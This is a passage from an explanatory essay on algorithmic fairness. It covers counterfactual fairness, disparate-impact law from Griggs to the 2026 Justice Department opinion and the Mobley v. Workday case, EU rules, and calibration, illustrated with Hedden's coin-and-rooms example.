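A is the protected trait and X is the other facts on record. Ŷₐ is the prediction a person receives with her actual trait, a, and Ŷₐ′ is the one she would have received with a different trait, a′. For every value y, the two predictions must have the same probability of being y.

*A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) gives the example of a 27-year-old man with an income of 65,000 and a 60% chance of a loan. Testing whether he would have the same chance if he were a woman takes more than changing "male" to "female" on the form, because sex influences other features, so his income might also have been different. The calculation first infers his background characteristics, U, from what is on record. It then changes his sex, A, and recomputes everything that A influences, while leaving U as it was.

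One of Kusner and colleagues' examples is an insurer that wants to predict accidents. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one race like red cars more than other people do, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. With A for race, X for liking red cars, U for aggressiveness and Y for accidents, the causal graph is

A → X ← U → Y

Each arrow runs from a cause to its effect. For example, let A be 1 for half the population and −1 for the other half, and let U have an average of 0 and a variance (a measure of spread) of 1. Let X = A + U and Y = U. If the insurer uses only X, the best-fitting linear prediction of Y is 0.5X. If it uses both X and A, the best prediction is X − A. The table shows a driver with A = 1 and U = 2.

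| | As she is (A = 1) | Had she been of the other race (A = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness, U | 2 | 2 |
| Liking for red cars, X | 3 | 1 |
| Accidents, Y | 2 | 2 |
| Blind prediction, 0.5X | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Prediction using race, X − A | 2 | 2 |

The insurer that ignores race unfairly charges her more because of her race. The insurer that uses race avoids this by subtracting the part of her liking for red cars that has nothing to do with how she drives.

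The result depends on the graph, though. If discrimination also made race a cause of Y, an insurer that fitted its prediction to X and A would no longer pass. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that data cannot fully determine which equations are right, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even experimental ones. They also acknowledge that a model that has passed every available test is still partly conjecture.

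The researchers tried the method on 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Their fair predictors used only what remained after removing the estimated influence of race and sex. Accuracy fell slightly, with a typical error of 0.873 using all the data, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.918 or 0.929 for the two fair versions. Both ordinary predictors gave different predictions when the researchers changed a student's race in the model. Changing sex made little difference, because sex had little effect on grades and exam scores. The test assumed that the researchers' causal model was true, so it shows how the method works but not whether law schools should trust it.

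A recidivism score that uses sex to avoid overstating women's risk will normally fail counterfactual fairness, because a woman would have received a higher score if she had been a man. A score that leaves out sex may fail too, since sex may influence the criminal record. Kusner and colleagues offer a variant that allows some causal routes and forbids others. For instance, if women apply to more competitive university departments, a modeller may accept this route from sex to rejection because the applicants chose it. The University of Toronto notes object that someone has to declare which routes are fair and has to know the true causal graph, which nobody does. Kusner and colleagues also argue that their approach avoids the conflict (proved in a later section) between the statistical criteria.

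### Whether race and sex can be isolated

Kusner and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs. Pearl described the central question in an employment discrimination case as whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and everything else had been the same. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, reports the objection that this framing reduces race to something like skin colour.

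In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) develop the objection using graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants. This gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it disappeared within departments. Pearl's causal graph has one arrow from sex to admission and another route through the choice of department. To isolate direct discrimination, he holds the department fixed and varies sex. This assumes modularity, which means that one can change any one of these causal links without changing the others.

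Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex works like that. They think many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is, just as hydrogen and oxygen atoms make up a water molecule rather than cause it. Part of being a man in our society is belonging to the group that people associate with maths. They compare sex with being Catholic. If every Catholic swapped Sunday Mass for a Saturday service at a synagogue, it would make little sense to assume that Catholicism was otherwise the same and had the same effects. They grant that an individual Catholic can skip Mass, but their point is about what the category means in society, so it would stand even if researchers could change one person's traits at will.

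They support this with the example of a university that rejects applicants with attached earlobes. That would be irrational and unkind, but it would lack what makes sex discrimination especially serious, because society doesn't sort people by their earlobes. If it did, and steered people with attached earlobes away from maths, rejecting them would be wrong in the same way as sex discrimination. So the social patterns that a causal graph separates from sex are the reason sex needs protection.

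If Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right, a hiring program that rewards maths degrees isn't blind to sex, even if it has no data on sex. Blindness would then be almost impossible to achieve. Such a program needn't be unjust, though, because, as they accept, we need a moral theory to decide when acting on sex is wrong. Kusner and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. They regard a change of race as shorthand for many smaller changes, each perhaps possible alone even if nobody could make them all together. But this addresses what experimenters can do, while Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are concerned with what the category would mean after the changes.

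In *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, Weinberger (2023) replies to Kohler-Hausmann's earlier article, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*. He points out that good experiments on discrimination don't change anyone's race. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent employers résumés under stereotypically black or white names and found that the name affected who got a call back. They varied a signal of race, which mattered because employers took it to indicate the applicant's race. Weinberger compares this to the art market. A researcher can't turn a forgery into an original but can list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The experiment measures the effect of authenticity on the price, even though the value of authenticity is a social creation.

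This is a convincing defence of the résumé experiment, but Weinberger admits that the method has limits. After the first presidential debate of 2016, academics restaged it with a man as Hillary Clinton and a woman as Donald Trump, copying the candidates' words and gestures. Many in the audience liked the male Clinton less than the original. It's unclear whether this clears voters of sexism, because people react differently to a smiling man and a smiling woman, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. Weinberger concludes that when the list of things to change has no obvious end, the question of what caused the audience's reaction has no clear meaning. He still thinks the law needs causal tests where they work, because otherwise it couldn't distinguish an employer who rejects someone for their race from one who simply dislikes them.

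The two sides are closer than they first appear. *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, a later article critical of such experiments, accepts that researchers can test for discrimination, provided they state what they take race to be and what they count as fair treatment. Weinberger likewise says that when past discrimination may have affected an applicant's qualifications, treating those qualifications as a legitimate reason for rejection requires a moral assumption.

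Weinberger's defence supports tests that swap the names in a file, including those that researchers now run on language models. It gives less support to Kusner and colleagues' criterion, which requires an estimate of what a student's grades would have been if she had been of another race all along. Weinberger says that hiring cases don't normally depend on how someone's whole life might have gone. He also leaves aside indirect proxies such as those in redlining. COMPAS has no question about race, so a tester using his method would have no answer to change, and the score would be the same whether or not a defendant's criminal record was serving as a proxy for race.

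## Disparate impact: neutral rules with unequal results

A bank that ignores race but uses postcodes may still turn down a much larger share of black applicants than white ones. American lawyers call this disparate impact, which occurs when a rule affects a protected group unequally without mentioning it. In some fields, including employment and housing, disparate impact is unlawful unless the organisation can justify the rule. Because software has no motives and claimants don't have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate, the doctrine suits complaints about automated decisions.

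### *Griggs v. Duke Power*

The doctrine began with a 1971 US Supreme Court ruling. Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. About 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. Neither requirement had much to do with job performance, and the lower courts found that the company had not meant to discriminate. The Supreme Court still ruled against the company, holding that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal law on job discrimination, also covers practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation".

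The lower courts may have been too generous to Duke Power. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion that attacks the doctrine's current form, recounts that the company had rigidly segregated its jobs by race and that it introduced a new written test on the day Title VII took effect.

In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII. A claim that reaches trial now has three steps:

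1. The claimant shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer then has to show that the practice is job-related for the position and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

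Claimants need to show more than a racially unbalanced workforce to get past the first step. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery pointed out that nonwhite people held most of the cannery jobs and white people held most of the others. The Supreme Court replied that they had not identified a practice that caused the difference, and that employers would resort to quotas if statistics alone could make them liable. The cause can be hard to isolate in a hiring algorithm, which may combine hundreds of facts about each applicant. Under the 1991 Act, however, claimants may challenge a whole decision process as one practice if they show that nobody can separate its parts for analysis.

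Title VII does not define business necessity, so courts must decide how strictly to read it. Barocas and Selbst argued in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that a model trained to predict something an employer legitimately cares about may qualify as a business necessity just by being accurate. A lenient reading would therefore excuse most competent software, including software that is accurate because it picks up the effects of past discrimination.

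### How large a disparity counts

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group, the agencies generally treat that as evidence of a disparate impact. In the worked example, the favourable decision is release. The court releases 500 of the 1,000 people in group A and 800 of the 1,000 in group B, so the ratio is

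50% ÷ 80% = 0.625

COMPAS produces almost the same result. In ProPublica's data, 41% of black defendants and 65% of white defendants got a low score, a ratio of 0.63.

An employer with these figures would probably have to justify its practice under Title VII, but a court would not, because Title VII covers only employment. The Supreme Court also held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that the Constitution does not forbid a law merely because it affects a greater proportion of one race than another, so a defendant in group A could not win release by pointing to the ratio.

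The ratio also depends on which outcome the investigator counts. If a court released 95% of one group and 99% of another, the ratio of release rates would be 0.96, well within the rule, but the ratio of detention rates would be five to one.

Small numbers cause a different problem. Suppose a firm interviews 5 of 10 applicants from one group and 8 of 10 from another. The ratio is 0.625 again, but if the firm handed out its 13 interviews at random among the 20 applicants, it would get a gap at least this wide 35% of the time. An investigator therefore needs a significance test, which estimates how easily chance could produce the gap. A common one divides the gap by its standard error, roughly the typical size of a gap due to chance:

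z = (p_B − p_A) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B)]

Here p_A and p_B are the two selection rates, p is the rate for both groups together, and n_A and n_B are the group sizes. z is 1.4 for the small firm and 14 for the court, which has the same rates but 1,000 people in each group. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), a case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that a social scientist would start to doubt chance as the explanation once z exceeds two or three.

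A statistically significant gap can still be trivial. If a job site put forward 50% of a million men and 49.8% of a million women, the difference would have a z-score of 2.8, but the ratio of the two rates would be 0.996. Screening systems that handle millions of applications will produce significant differences almost everywhere, so investigators also need the ratio to identify the ones that matter.

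### Demographic parity

A stricter standard, demographic parity, requires equal rates of favourable decisions in each group. If D = 1 stands for a favourable decision and G for a person's group, the condition is

P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B)

The four-fifths rule accepts any ratio from 0.8 up, but it differs from demographic parity in more than its tolerance. An employer who fails the rule only has to explain the gap, whereas someone who defines fairness as demographic parity considers the gap itself wrong.

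The worked example shows why few people go that far. Suppose the court wants parity but still wants to detain 700 people, 350 from each group. If it has only the flags to go by, it has to release 150 flagged people from group A and detain 150 unflagged people from group B, choosing both at random. About 105 of those released will reoffend, and about 139 of those newly detained would not have. A finer score would let the court choose better, but those 139 people would still have a strong complaint. Detention is supposed to depend on how dangerous someone is, and the court has jailed them to balance its numbers, which is partiality in the sense defined earlier.

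The court could instead release 300 more people from group A and keep its decisions for group B the same. It would then treat nobody in group B worse, but about 210 of the 300 would reoffend, and their victims could object to the releases.

Demographic parity also permits decision-makers to treat individuals carelessly. Dwork and colleagues describe an employer who satisfies it by interviewing the right share of a minority, but deliberately picks the group's weaker candidates so that their poor results can excuse discrimination later.

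Groups can also differ in relevant ways without anyone having treated them unfairly. Far more men than women are in prison, but hardly anyone thinks courts should jail more women to make the numbers equal. The gap is still worth investigating, since courts might be too lenient with women or too harsh with men. Most philosophers who write on the subject, and the law, treat a disparity as a reason to ask for a justification, and accept that there may be a good one.

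A disparate impact claim can survive even when the overall results are equal. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), about 54% of black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted about 23% of the black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that the final result disproved discrimination. The Supreme Court disagreed because Title VII protects individuals, and black candidates who had failed a test that may not have been relevant to the job didn't benefit when others were promoted.

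Demographic parity has one practical advantage in that it requires no record of outcomes. An auditor who distrusts arrest figures can still compare release rates. But the auditor learns nothing from this comparison about whether the decisions were right. When base rates differ, parity also conflicts with the criteria in the next two sections.

### Why unequal results might matter

If a disparity isn't unfair in itself, defenders of the doctrine have to explain why an employer should be held responsible for one. They have offered at least three explanations, and it matters which is correct.

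Disparities may help uncover hidden discrimination. An employer who wants to keep out black applicants won't admit it, but he can choose a requirement that he knows few of them meet. If the requirement is useless to the business, a hidden motive becomes the most likely explanation. Duke Power's new test fits this account well. Justice Antonin Scalia suggested in 2009 that disparate impact might survive as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination, and the Office of Legal Counsel now regards that as its only constitutional use. But the account fits software badly. If only hidden intent matters, the women's college graduates whom a program marked down have no complaint until somebody notices the pattern and decides to keep it.

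The American law professor Deborah Hellman argues in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018) that people have a duty not to make an earlier injustice worse by using its effects as a reason to harm its victims again. The victims can object to such treatment whatever the motive behind it. For example, North Carolina sent black children to inferior segregated schools, and Duke Power then turned them away as adults because they lacked the education it required. Other reasons can outweigh the duty, so a hospital may still refuse to employ a surgeon who is unqualified because of bad schooling.

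In a later article, *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman distinguishes two ways injustice affects data. It can make the data inaccurate, as heavier policing does to arrest figures. It can also change the facts that the data accurately record, as when housing discrimination has left a family poorer and therefore more likely to default. Better measurement would fix only the first problem. This distinction is the most useful part of her account for AI, because developers often answer charges of unfairness by showing that their predictions are accurate, but a lender can compound an injustice even with a perfectly accurate prediction.

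Her duty doesn't quite match the law. A white applicant who went to a terrible school because of official neglect seems to be owed the same consideration, yet Title VII gives him no claim on that ground. Most employers would also be unable to trace each applicant's disadvantages to past wrongs.

Benjamin Eidelson, another American law professor, distinguishes this complaint from a concern about the overall pattern of inequality. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (2021), he points out that if qualifications are unevenly spread between groups, a procedure that sorts people accurately will reproduce the pattern, while a more random one would disturb it. When one race holds most of the good jobs and another most of the bad ones, the pattern can undermine people's equal status and narrow the opportunities of the next generation. Accurate prediction can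 add to this harm. The harm also explains why the law attends to race and sex but not to traits such as attached earlobes. But it falls on society over time, and a bail judge has to decide what one defendant is due, so Eidelson's concern is a stronger reason for a legislature to change a rule than for a judge to depart from it.

These accounts differ on who can sue. The US Commission on Civil Rights argued in 1981 that the doctrine made no sense for white men, and some law professors have agreed. The Office of Legal Counsel rejects this view. It cites language in *Griggs* that covers any group, "minority or majority", and a 2025 ruling, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, which held that majority plaintiffs face no extra burden, though *Ames* concerned only disparate treatment. A white man excluded by a pointless requirement has as good a case as anyone if the aim is to expose hidden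 motives, but usually has none if the aim is to break up a racial pattern. The even-handed wording of Title VII supports the hidden-motive account, but in *Griggs* the Supreme Court ruled against an employer whom the lower courts had cleared of any bad motive, so none of the three accounts explains the whole doctrine.

### *Ricci* and the pressure to decide by race

The main objection to the doctrine is that it causes the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. An employer who has to answer for a racial gap can protect himself by closing it, and the quickest way to close it is to pick people by race.

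Critics' best example comes from New Haven, Connecticut, where the fire department set a promotion exam in 2003. Among candidates for lieutenant, 58% of white firefighters passed, compared with 32% of black and 20% of Hispanic firefighters. These figures fall well short of the four-fifths rule. Fearing a disparate-impact suit, the city threw out the results, and firefighters who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, which the city could justify only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. The gap in pass rates was not enough, because the exam was job-related and the city could not point to an equally good alternative that it had refused.

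Scalia agreed with the result but wanted to go further, writing that the doctrine puts a "racial thumb on the scales" because it makes employers examine the racial results of their policies and act on them. If the Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, he argued, the government can't require employers to do it either. The Court left that question open. The Office of Legal Counsel adds that nearly every qualification has a disparate impact on some group, so employers are under constant pressure to act on racial results.

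Defenders reply that employers don't need quotas, because the law lets them keep a job-related test even if it produces a disparity. New Haven misjudged the law and would probably have won the suit it feared. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that the city was not liable but thinks this proves its point, because the fear of liability was enough to make the city act. One city's reaction is weak evidence about employers in general, but the argument is stronger where it is expensive to prove that a test is job-related. Under the 1978 guidelines, an employer who wants to show that test scores predict performance has to document 34 "essential" items, and a small firm might well prefer to adjust its hiring numbers.

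Changing a rule before it is applied also differs from changing its results afterward. New Haven's firefighters had studied for the exam and passed it before the city discarded their scores. A city that designs a better exam before anyone takes it deprives nobody of a promotion they have earned. The majority in *Ricci* recognized this difference and allowed employers to consider beforehand how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair opportunity. The distinction is important for software because developers normally test it before they use it on anybody.

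### Equally accurate models with smaller disparities

The doctrine's third step has more force against software than against written exams, because developers can produce alternatives easily. A fire department may need months to write a new exam, while a developer can retrain a model hundreds of times with different inputs, settings and random starting points. Many of the resulting models will be about equally accurate overall but give different results for particular people, which researchers call model multiplicity. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Black, Koepke and colleagues argue that a less discriminatory model is therefore usually available, and that companies in fields covered by civil rights law should have a duty to look for one.

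A simple search trains many models, discards any that are less accurate than the original and keeps the one with the smallest gap in selection rates. A more direct method includes the gap in the quantity that the computer minimises during training:

prediction error + λ × gap between the groups

The developer chooses λ. When λ is zero, training optimizes only for accuracy, and higher values trade some accuracy for a smaller gap. The developer needs to know people's groups during training, but the finished model need not use them.

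Suppose such a search finds a second model for the court in the worked example:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Released, group A | 50% | 58% |
| Released, group B | 80% | 72% |
| Ratio | 0.625 | 0.81 |
| Reoffenders detained, both groups | 490 | 490 |
| Others detained, both groups | 210 | 210 |
| Others detained, group A | 150 | 110 |
| Others detained, group B | 60 | 100 |

The second model passes the four-fifths rule, and the court makes exactly as many mistakes of each kind as before, so it would be hard to defend the first model on grounds of public safety. But under the second model the court jails 40 more people in group B who would not have reoffended, and 40 fewer in group A. Whether that is fairer depends on why the court should care about the gap. Someone who thinks the gap reflects past injustice to group A has a reason to prefer the second model, while someone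 who cares only about total errors has no reason to prefer either.

Real comparisons are harder than this one. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas warn that a model can look equally accurate and less discriminatory on past cases but not on new ones. They conclude that the legal definition cannot be purely numerical and has to include a standard of reasonableness. Courts would also have to decide how much accuracy an employer may be asked to give up. The Office of Legal Counsel would not require an employer to give up any. In its view, the alternative has to work just as well and cost no more, and the employer wins if either point is reasonably debatable.

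The Office also holds that a facially neutral action is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter a racial balance. A company that chose the second model because of its smaller racial gap would seem to violate that principle, yet Title VII makes the company liable if it refuses an equally effective alternative. One way to resolve this conflict is to treat the design stage separately, as the Court did in *Ricci*. Choosing between two rules that both ignore race is different from deciding a person's case by race, even if the chooser knows how each rule affects each race. But this distinction is less comfortable than it first looks, because the new model flags some people in group B who would have gone free under the old one.

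### American federal law since 2025

On 23 April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), it directed the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and other federal agencies to give disparate-impact claims a lower priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI, which bars discrimination by bodies that receive federal money. It argued that Title VI forbids only intentional discrimination. Federally funded courts and welfare offices fall under Title VI, so this change bears on risk scores as well as hiring.

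The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on 9 June 2026, at the request of the EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas. It concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for effects alone and so push them to decide by race. To keep Title VII itself constitutional, the Office reads each step of a claim narrowly. A claimant must prove that the specific practice caused the gap and must produce an equally effective alternative. The employer has to show only that the practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. The Office treats aptitude tests, SAT scores and criminal background checks as job-related unless someone proves otherwise.

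On that reading, almost any hiring model with a plausible link to performance would be lawful, whatever its effects. The reading is hard to reconcile with the statute, because Congress wrote "business necessity" and the Office takes this to include what is merely convenient or helpful. It also means the doctrine would cover little that a claim of intentional discrimination does not already cover. The Office accepts that claimants may still use statistics as evidence of intent.

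The DOJ opinion changes less than its conclusion suggests. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) explains that it does not alter Title VII or stop workers from suing, and Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that it binds only the EEOC. It also does not address age discrimination, because age classifications receive less constitutional scrutiny than racial ones. Judges may still find its reasoning persuasive. *Office of Legal Counsel Concludes That Disparate Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a Volokh Conspiracy post supporting the opinion, predicts that the EEOC will sue companies that have made decisions by race to avoid disparate-impact suits, which would bring Scalia's question before the Supreme Court.

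Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson, law professors at Washington University in St. Louis and Columbia, answered the opinion in November 2026. In their abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they accuse the Office of inventing a conflict with equal protection and of offering no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They also deny that Title VII requires racial proportionality. The Office had called the guidelines a "qualified" proportionality mandate, conceding that employers have a defence, so the dispute is about how hard that defence should be to establish. On the evidence, Kim and Johnson have the stronger case, because the Office relies on *Ricci*, employers' incentives and judges' predictions, and gives no figures on how often employers respond by using quotas.

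The EEOC has meanwhile been moving to withdraw its own guidance. In October 2026 it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, according to Colvin's *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* (2026). It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports. Withdrawing these 1978 guidelines would remove the four-fifths rule's official standing, although courts could still use ratios and significance tests as evidence.

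On 8 December the agency voted to stop requiring tens of thousands of companies to report the make-up of their workforces, according to the Associated Press article *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026). Investigators need such data to detect a disparity, so the change may matter more in practice than the constitutional argument.

### The Workday case

The leading case applying the doctrine to AI is a private lawsuit, *Mobley v. Workday*. Workday, a Californian company, sells hiring software to employers. Derek Mobley, a black man over 40 who has disabilities, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform from 2017 onward and got none of them. He sued in 2023. The EEOC had never brought an AI case of its own, but it filed a brief on his side, as Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) records.

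One Workday tool, Candidate Skills Match, extracts the skills listed in a job posting and in an application and grades the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs allege that another tool detects which kinds of candidates an employer disfavours and then recommends fewer of them. Workday says this second tool only connects employers to AI features made by other companies. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out both accounts without deciding between them.

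The judge, Rita Lin, dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination in 2024 and let the disparate-impact claims continue. According to Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, she also accepted that Workday might be liable as its customers' "agent", because they had plausibly given it the job of rejecting applicants. If that theory succeeds, the makers of screening software will have to defend its effects, which would otherwise be left to thousands of separate employers.

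In May 2025 Lin let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join the age claim. Workday objected that these people had different qualifications, had applied to different employers, and might number in the hundreds of millions. Lin replied that they were alike in the relevant way, since the same system had allegedly made them all "compete on unequal footing." Her ruling applies the maxim that like cases should be treated alike, because the question before her was how the software affected older applicants as a group.

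Lin held in March 2026 that the federal age discrimination law lets job applicants, as well as employees, bring disparate-impact claims. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled the other way (HR Dive, 2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal the point early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The Justice Department's opinion does not cover this part of the case because it concerns age. Mobley's race claim under Title VII is more vulnerable to that opinion.

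In June 2026 Lin ruled that California's discrimination law applies to Workday even when it screens people outside the state, because it allegedly runs its tools from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for illness to proceed. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) quotes the company's reply that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". That would be a good answer to a charge of disparate treatment, but not to one of disparate impact, which already assumes that the rule is neutral on its face.

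Nobody has proved that Workday's tools have a disparate impact on anyone. A hundred rejections are suggestive, but younger and white applicants get rejected too, and only a comparison of rejection rates would show a difference. The plaintiffs have had trouble getting those figures. In May 2026 a magistrate judge held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, since its lawyers had selected the data and used the results. She also ruled that applicants' records belong to Workday's customers, so Workday doesn't have to hand them over (CDF Labor Law, 2026). A company can therefore test its software for disparities, announce that it does so, and keep the results secret.

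### American states and the European Union

Several American states and cities have their own rules, which the federal retreat does not repeal. New York City requires a yearly independent audit of automated hiring tools. Employers must publish the ratio of selection rates by sex and race, but the city sets no minimum ratio. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, and specifically to use postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. California's employment regulations of October 2025 apply its discrimination law to automated systems and make an employer's anti-bias testing relevant to its defence. This gives companies a reason to disclose tests they might otherwise keep privileged. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would require employers using high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from discrimination.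 HR Dive reported that, as of March 2026, the law was due to take effect at the end of June.

The European Union's equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 defines it as a neutral rule or practice that would put people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. The directive contains no four-fifths rule, so courts judge the size of the disadvantage case by case. The directive covers welfare, healthcare and housing as well as jobs, and it binds public bodies. A claimant who loses benefits because of a biased scoring system can rely on it without proving intent, whereas an American relying on the Constitution would have to prove intent.

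The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone has suffered a disadvantage. Its high-risk category includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring, deciding on public benefits and helping judges apply the law. Developers of these systems must check training data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. Under strict conditions, they may process sensitive data such as race to find and correct those biases. The Act sets no limit on how unequal the results may be. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the latest.

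## Calibration: whether a score means the same for every group

Comparing release rates does not show whether the predictions behind them were reliable, which a judge using a risk score needs to know first. If a score of 7 meant a 60% chance of reoffending for white defendants and a 40% chance for black defendants, she would have to know a defendant's race to interpret his score. Northpointe defended COMPAS by arguing that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

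A score is calibrated within groups if, in every group, a share s of the people with score s are positives:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and every group g

Y = 1 means that the person is a positive, S is the score and G is the group. Some writers use a weaker version, in which the share of positives among people with score s must be the same in each group but needn't equal s. COMPAS could meet only the weaker version, because its scores from 1 to 10 rank defendants and aren't probabilities.

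Predictive parity, which requires equal PPVs, is less demanding in another way, because it covers only the people the system flags. The system in the worked example satisfies it, since 70% of the people it flags reoffend in both groups. But among the people it doesn't flag, 150 of 500 in group A reoffend (30%), compared with 60 of 800 in group B (7.5%). If a judge treats everyone who isn't flagged as low risk and releases them, the people she releases from group A will be four times as likely to reoffend as those from group B. If the court instead gave flagged people a score of 0.7 and everyone else a score of 0.3, the scores would be calibrated for group A, but the lower score would be four times too high for group B.

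Both conditions concern evidence. Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) links equal predictive accuracy to what someone who sees a score ought to believe about the person who received it. That link does not settle whether fairness requires scores to be equally good evidence for everyone, or whether it requires anything more.

### People, coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden gave an influential argument for singling out calibration in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He considers eleven statistical conditions that researchers have proposed as requirements of fairness, including calibration within groups, predictive parity, equal error rates and demographic parity. The argument runs as follows:

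1. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a condition, fairness does not require that condition.
2. A predictor that knows each person's true chance of an outcome, and goes by nothing else, can be perfectly fair.
3. Such a predictor can violate ten of the eleven conditions, even when base rates are equal.
4. So fairness requires none of those ten.

To support the second and third steps, Hedden imagines people who each receive a biased coin at random. Each coin is labeled with its exact chance of landing heads. The people go at random into room A or room B, and the task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The predictor uses the number on each person's coin as that person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

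Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest, the results are these:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 10 of 20 = 50% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| Predicted heads | 12 of 20 = 60% | 10 of 20 = 50% |
| False positive rate | 3 of 10 = 30% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
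| False negative rate | 1 of 10 = 10% | 4 of 10 = 40% |
| PPV | 9 of 12 = 75% | 6 of 10 = 60% |

Calibration holds because 75% of the people with a score of 0.75 get heads, and the other scores also match the rate of heads. Every other measure differs between the rooms. The predictor makes twice as many mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to fair and so harder to predict, even though it treats every coin the same way.

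The example also shows that a calibrated score doesn't guarantee predictive parity. Investigators use a similar comparison to detect biased policing. According to *Appearing unfair in the wrong direction*, a post on the forum LessWrong, investigators assume that if officers find contraband less often when searching one group, they must be searching that group on weaker suspicion. An investigator who applied this test to Hedden's rooms would conclude that the predictor uses a lower threshold in room B, even though the threshold is 0.5 in both rooms.

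### Whether rooms can stand in for races

One possible objection to the second step is that a guess about a coin can't be unfair because nothing depends on it. Hedden answers that even if we attached prizes and penalties to the predictions, they still wouldn't be unfair to anyone because of their room. He also thinks that if a condition applies to predictions at all, it should apply whether or not anyone acts on them.

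The rooms differ from races in more important ways. Hedden acknowledges that nobody has oppressed the people in room B, and that being in a room doesn't affect how a coin lands, whereas race affects how people live and what records they have. He replies that one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that fairness always requires something. That is correct, but a defender of equal error rates can still say that fairness requires them between races, where a gap may be due to past injustice, and not between rooms, where it can't be. The coin example doesn't refute this more limited claim. Hedden also allows that a violation of the ten conditions may be evidence of unfairness, and that a fair prediction can lead to an unfair decision.

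The example also could not have counted against calibration, because a predictor that reports everyone's true chance will be calibrated, apart from luck, however people are sorted into rooms. Hedden argues for calibration only briefly. He says that if a score were stronger evidence in one group than in another, relying on it would seem to amount to treating people differently because of their group.

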